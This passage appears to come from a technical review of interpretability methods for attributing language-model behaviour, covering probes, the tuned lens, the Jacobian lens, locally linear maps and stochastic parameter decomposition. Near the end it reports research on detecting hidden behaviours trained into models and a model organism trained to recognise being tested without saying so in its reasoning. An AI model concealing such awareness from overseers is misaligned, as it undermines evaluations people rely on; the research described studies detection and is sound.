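This can also happen when the features are only approximately equal. Suppose $z_1$ has a variance of 1, and $z_2$ equals $z_1$ plus independent noise with variance $\tau^2 = 0.01$. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ times the sum of the squared weights, the best probe has weights of about 1.00 and 0.90. It explains 99.5% of the variance in the score, yet nearly half the credit goes to the wrong feature. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.001 changes the weights to 1.83 and 0.17. The ratio of the first weight to the second is $1 + \tau^2/\lambda$, so the probe separates the features only if $\tau^2$ is large compared with $\lambda$.

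Gradients can also differ when the data cover every direction. The functions $z$ and $z + 0.01\sin(1000z)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes differ by as much as 10.

In that case the simpler function predicts the effect of a large change better, because the rapid wiggles hardly affect the total. An approximation can therefore predict the effect of patching better than the network's own gradient. In the tanh example, suppose the data contain only $a = 0$ and $a = 2$. A straight line through these two points has a slope of 0.482 and predicts the effect of removing the feature exactly, while the gradient at $a = 2$ does not. How good a probe's attributions are depends on which changes one wants to predict and whether the training data contain similar changes.

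### Testing the lens's directions

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens, their affine approximation of the later layers, depends on the same directions as the model. They removed a direction by setting every activation's component along it to the average, and measured its influence by how much the output distribution changed. They searched for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed the same directions in the model itself.

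In Pythia-410M, directions with more influence on the lens tended to have more influence on the model too. None of the directions tested strongly affected the lens but hardly affected the model, as $z_2$ would in the example above. Directions that barely affected the lens still affected the model at least slightly.

Two directions can have equally large effects but raise the probability of different answers, so Belrose and colleagues also compared how the probabilities changed in the lens and in the model. The changes agreed better in later layers, and better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This is good evidence that the tuned lens matches more than the model's outputs. But the influences are averages over many inputs, so they don't establish that the lens gives the right attribution on a particular prompt.

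### Fitting the derivatives

Instead of hoping that the gradients match, one can train for it. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, fit a network to a function's derivatives as well as its values. For an auxiliary classifier $q$ and a readout $s$, a loss of this kind is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(q(z)-s(z)\big)^2 + \lVert \nabla q(z) - \nabla s(z)\rVert^2\Big].$$

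In the example with equal features, the gradient of the probe $z_1 + z_2$ is $(1,1)$ and the gradient of the readout is $(2,0)$. The first term is zero, but the second is 2. Only the probe $2z_1$ makes both terms zero, and a single example is enough to identify it.

Computing the target gradient takes one backward pass through the readout per example, and the gradient is treated as a constant during training. If $q$ is nonlinear, training requires differentiating twice, but only through the small classifier. Czarnecki and colleagues save computation when there are many outputs by comparing derivatives along random directions instead of computing whole Jacobians.

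An affine classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so it can't match a readout whose gradient varies. If training fits only the derivatives under squared error, the best affine classifier has a gradient equal to the readout's average gradient. In the tanh example with equal numbers of zeros and twos, that average is $(1 + 0.071)/2 = 0.535$, slightly steeper than the line through the two points.

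In *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to predict the gradient directly from the activation. They wanted to update early layers without waiting for the backward pass. The small network learns from real gradients when they arrive, or from the predictions of a similar network at a later layer. They predicted the gradient of the training loss, which shrinks as the network fits its data. For attribution, one would predict the gradient of the target score instead.

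A predicted gradient needn't be the gradient of any function. Suppose the small network predicts the gradient $(z_2, 0)$, and we add up the predicted changes as both features go from 0 to 1. The total is 0 if we raise $z_1$ first and 1 if we raise $z_2$ first, but a real score would change by the same amount in either order. Czarnecki and colleagues avoid this problem by training a network to predict the loss, fitting its derivative to the real gradient, and using that derivative as the synthetic gradient.

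None of these methods makes a penalty on the auxiliary classifier affect the readout. They can give better attributions for a network at one point in training, but further training changes the network, so the approximation has to be refitted.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic use the average derivative to replace the later layers of a language model. For layer $\ell$, their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the matrix

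$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final activation at the same or a later position $t'$. The average runs over pairs of positions and a large set of prompts. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the activations.
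2. For each coordinate of the final activation, add up that coordinate over all positions and run backwards from the sum.
3. At every layer, average the resulting gradients over positions. This gives one row of that layer's matrix.
4. Repeat for other prompts and average the matrices.

A token can't affect earlier positions, so the gradient at each position includes only effects on that position and later ones. Each backward pass computes gradients for all layers, but a model with 5,000 numbers in each activation vector needs 5,000 passes per prompt. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, although ten prompts were enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses on their main tests. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports that fitting with 1,000 prompts took about three hours for Qwen3.6-27B.

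The J-lens reads an activation by multiplying it by $J_\ell$, then applying the model's usual normalisation and unembedding, $W_U$. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

Before normalisation, the lens gives each word a linear score. If $w$ is the word's row in $W_U$, the gradient of this score is $J_\ell^\top w$, which Gurnee and colleagues call the word's J-lens vector. A feature with value $f$ and direction $d$ therefore contributes $f\,(w\cdot J_\ell d)$ to the score. This is also a closed formula, but it gives the feature's average effect on the word's score across many contexts, which can differ from its effect in the current prompt.

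### Better predictions and worse explanations

The tuned lens and the J-lens are good at different things. Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses, including these two, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 using six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens was the best at ranking this concept highly on every set. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

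The order was reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was the most accurate at every depth, and the J-lens was less accurate than the logit lens through most of the network. But on prompts that required several steps of factual recall, removing the J-lens vector for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction given by either of the other lenses.

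Matching outputs isn't enough, because fitting can improve an approximation's predictions almost without changing its gradients. This happened in the first third of the model, where the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens, but the directions that the two lenses associated with each word were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. Nearly all the difference in predictions came from the tuned lens's bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the activation. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias, the two lenses gave nearly identical predictions.

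These tests don't show that the J-lens accurately estimates patching effects. A larger change after removing a direction means that the direction matters more, not that the lens predicted the size of the change. The prompts also test for intermediate concepts that can be named in a single token, which suits a method that reads out words.

### Interventions along J-lens vectors

A swap test provides stronger evidence that the model uses these directions. To exchange two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues put their J-lens vectors in a matrix $V$ with two columns and find the activation's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. They then swap the two coordinates and leave the rest of the activation unchanged:

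$$h' = h + V\,\big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big).$$

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers 8, and swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changes the answer to 6. The later layers had to work out the new answer from the concept of an ant, so the "ant" direction does more than make the model say "ant".

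The method often fails, though. *J-Space* (2026) reports a test that used the same kind of swap to try to change the answers to several different questions. The model gave the intended new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-lens finds the important part of a concept. They took the average activation for a concept, minus a baseline, and split it into a sum of at most 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part contained 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped in another item using either the J-lens part or the remainder, scaled to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-lens part and 5% with the remainder. It did so in 88% of trials with the original J-lens vectors.

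This result fits the earlier distinction between encoding and use, since most of the variation associated with a concept had little effect on whether the model could name it. But the test measures naming, and the J-lens selects directions by their effect on words, so the rest of the variation could matter more for other behaviour. For example, swapping Spanish for French changed which language the model named, but the model could still continue a Spanish passage in Spanish.

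### What averaging keeps

An average derivative handles the example with equal features correctly. The readout's derivative is $(2,0)$ on every input, so the average is $(2,0)$ too, even though the data alone can't distinguish the two features.

But averaging can also remove a real effect. Suppose $s = z_1z_2$, and $z_2$ is equally often 1 and −1. The derivative with respect to $z_1$ is $z_2$, which averages to zero, although changing $z_1$ changes the score on every input. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, describe this using three factors. For a unit direction $v$, the length of the lens's response is

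$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response in the final activation. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the response's direction is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). In the product example, $a$ is 1 but $\rho_c$ is 0. The lens therefore favours features whose effects are large and similar across contexts. A document's topic is more likely to have such effects than a word's part of speech, because part of speech matters mainly for the next few words.

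None of these factors depends on how much the activation varies along $v$. Ostrow and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the small share of variance that J-lens vectors explain.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate the J-lens to linear regression instead. If $f$ maps an activation $h$ to the average of the final activations at its own and later positions, and $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution with an invertible covariance matrix, then

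$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares fit, so under these conditions averaging the derivatives gives the same matrix as fitting the outputs. The condition on the covariance excludes features that are always equal, for which fitting the outputs fails.

Ostrow and colleagues object that activations in transformers are far from Gaussian, since a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The two slopes can then differ. In the tanh example, with only zeros and twos in the data, the average derivative is 0.535 and the least-squares slope is 0.482. Yan and colleagues give a formula for this difference. They find in Qwen3-8B that both the difference and the error from treating the later layers as linear shrink closer to the output. Their theorem is a useful reference case, but it can't justify the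 J-lens at early layers, where both are largest.

They also find that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest values improved the lens's readouts, so the plain average seems to include a lot of noise.

### Replications and limits

Results on other models mostly support the basic finding. On Gemma-3-4B, *J-Space* shows the J-lens ranking "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 on a single similar prompt about webs, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. However, *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on a much older model.

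Wang and Reid repeated the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B and two looped models, which apply the same layers several times. One of these, Ouro, runs its 48 layers four times, and its training makes the state at the end of each loop readable as a prediction. Wang and Reid used a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. They took activations that represented Italy, mapped them to a later layer with an averaged Jacobian, and tested whether the concept survived:

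| Model and route | Layers crossed | Cosine similarity to the real later activation | Italy recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, from one loop to the next | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The Qwen lens had the lowest overall similarity, and its top prediction matched the model's only 2% of the time, but it still preserved the concept. The lens that crossed an Ouro loop matched better overall but lost the concept. Wang and Reid suggest that Ouro turns its conclusions into a prediction at the end of each loop and then encodes them again nonlinearly. Overall agreement was a poor guide to whether the approximation preserved a particular feature, so it is safer to test the feature directly.

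Most readouts in the first third of a model are noisy. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* attributes this to errors that build up over many layers, and uses the altered backward pass from relevance patching. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the R-lens treats the scale factor in each normalisation and part of each activation function as constants, and halves the gradient to each factor of a product. The model's forward computation stays the same.

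The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, uses a similar backward pass. It also groups activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each and combines the results with learned weights. Training chooses the weights that best reveal the intermediate step on labelled problems, so this version depends on those problems as well as the model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used both lenses to look for hidden behaviours trained into a model. They computed the difference between the weights before and after training, extracted its main directions and translated them into words. The J++-lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. The J-lens improved the typical rank across layers in 10 of them, but it rarely improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. When they applied the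 lenses to differences between activations instead, the results were mixed.

Another test used a model whose internal state was partly known. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried 22 ways of predicting the symbol from J-lens scores for words about testing and deployment. None was reliable, and neither were linear probes or a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They fitted the lens on the model before this training, which may have made the lens less accurate. The symbol is also only an indirect label for what the model recognised.

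Barez and colleagues note that the J-lens works mainly with single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. That limit comes from the vocabulary, so $J_\ell$ can still estimate how a feature changes the final activation when the result isn't translated into words.

### Exact linear maps for one input

The J-lens uses the same matrix for every input, which introduces some error on each. A matrix chosen for a single input can reproduce the output exactly. In a ReLU network without biases, the Jacobian at that input is such a matrix, because the output equals the Jacobian times the input. In the tiny readout from the first section, the gradient at $(2,1)$ is $(2,7)$, and $2\times 2 + 7\times 1 = 11$, which is the score.

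*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extends this to language models by treating selected quantities as constants in the backward pass. For an activation function of the form $x\,\sigma(x)$, holding $\sigma(x)$ at its value for the current input makes the function linear in $x$. Holding the attention weights and normalisation factors constant makes the attention and normalisation steps linear too. The resulting matrices reproduce the model's output for that input, up to rounding error.

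An approximation that reproduces the output on one input doesn't necessarily give correct attributions. For $s = z_1z_2$ at $(1,1)$, holding $z_2$ constant gives the linear map $(1,0)$, which assigns all the credit to $z_1$. Holding $z_1$ constant assigns all the credit to $z_2$, and splitting the product evenly assigns half to each feature. All three approximations reproduce the score exactly, but removing either feature alone changes the score by −1.

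The exact map also applies only to the input used to compute it, as the error of attribution patching in the tiny readout showed. It is useful for studying how one output was assembled from its parts. The J-lens is less accurate on any one input, but its directions are more likely to work on other inputs because they come from many contexts.

### Learning importance from ablations

A small network can also learn which components matter from the effects of removing them, without using gradients as the measure of importance. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) does this for parts of a network's weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components and aims to use as few as possible on each input.

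Its predecessor, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate each component's importance. It kept a fixed number of components with the highest estimates and trained the decomposition so that they alone reproduced the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. The method would also leave out an important component if saturation gave it a gradient estimate near zero.

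SPD instead gives each component a small network that predicts its importance, $g$, between 0 and 1. During training, it multiplies the component by a random mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with $g = 1$ always stays intact, while one with $g = 0$ can be reduced by any amount. One part of the loss penalises changes in the network's output under these masks, and another pushes the importances towards zero. A component can therefore get a low importance only if the output survives its partial or complete removal.

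In the tanh example, suppose one component supplies the whole value $a = 2$. With $g = 0$, random masks produce a mean squared change of 0.17 in the output, so training pushes $g$ up. The gradient at $a = 2$ predicts a squared change of only 0.02 for complete removal. SPD still uses ordinary gradients to train its small networks, but it computes them on runs in which the component has been reduced.

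SPD recovered the known mechanisms of small test networks better than its predecessor, and it also worked on somewhat larger ones. Its importances indicate which components can be reduced together without changing the output, but they don't measure the size or direction of an effect. If either of two components is enough to produce the output, only one has to stay, so training may give one an importance of 1 and the other 0 even though they have the same role.

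The small networks can also lack the information they need. In the original version, each one receives only how strongly the current input activates its own component. For $s = z_1z_2$, the component that supplies $z_1$ matters only when $z_2$ is nonzero, but its importance network receives only $z_1$. It therefore has to predict a high importance whenever $z_1$ might matter, even on inputs where $z_2$ is zero.

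Random masks can miss rare combinations too. Suppose the output fails only when ten supposedly unimportant components all have masks below 0.1. If each has $g = 0$, this happens once in ten billion draws, so it will almost certainly never occur in training. Choosing the masks that cause the most damage would be a stricter test.
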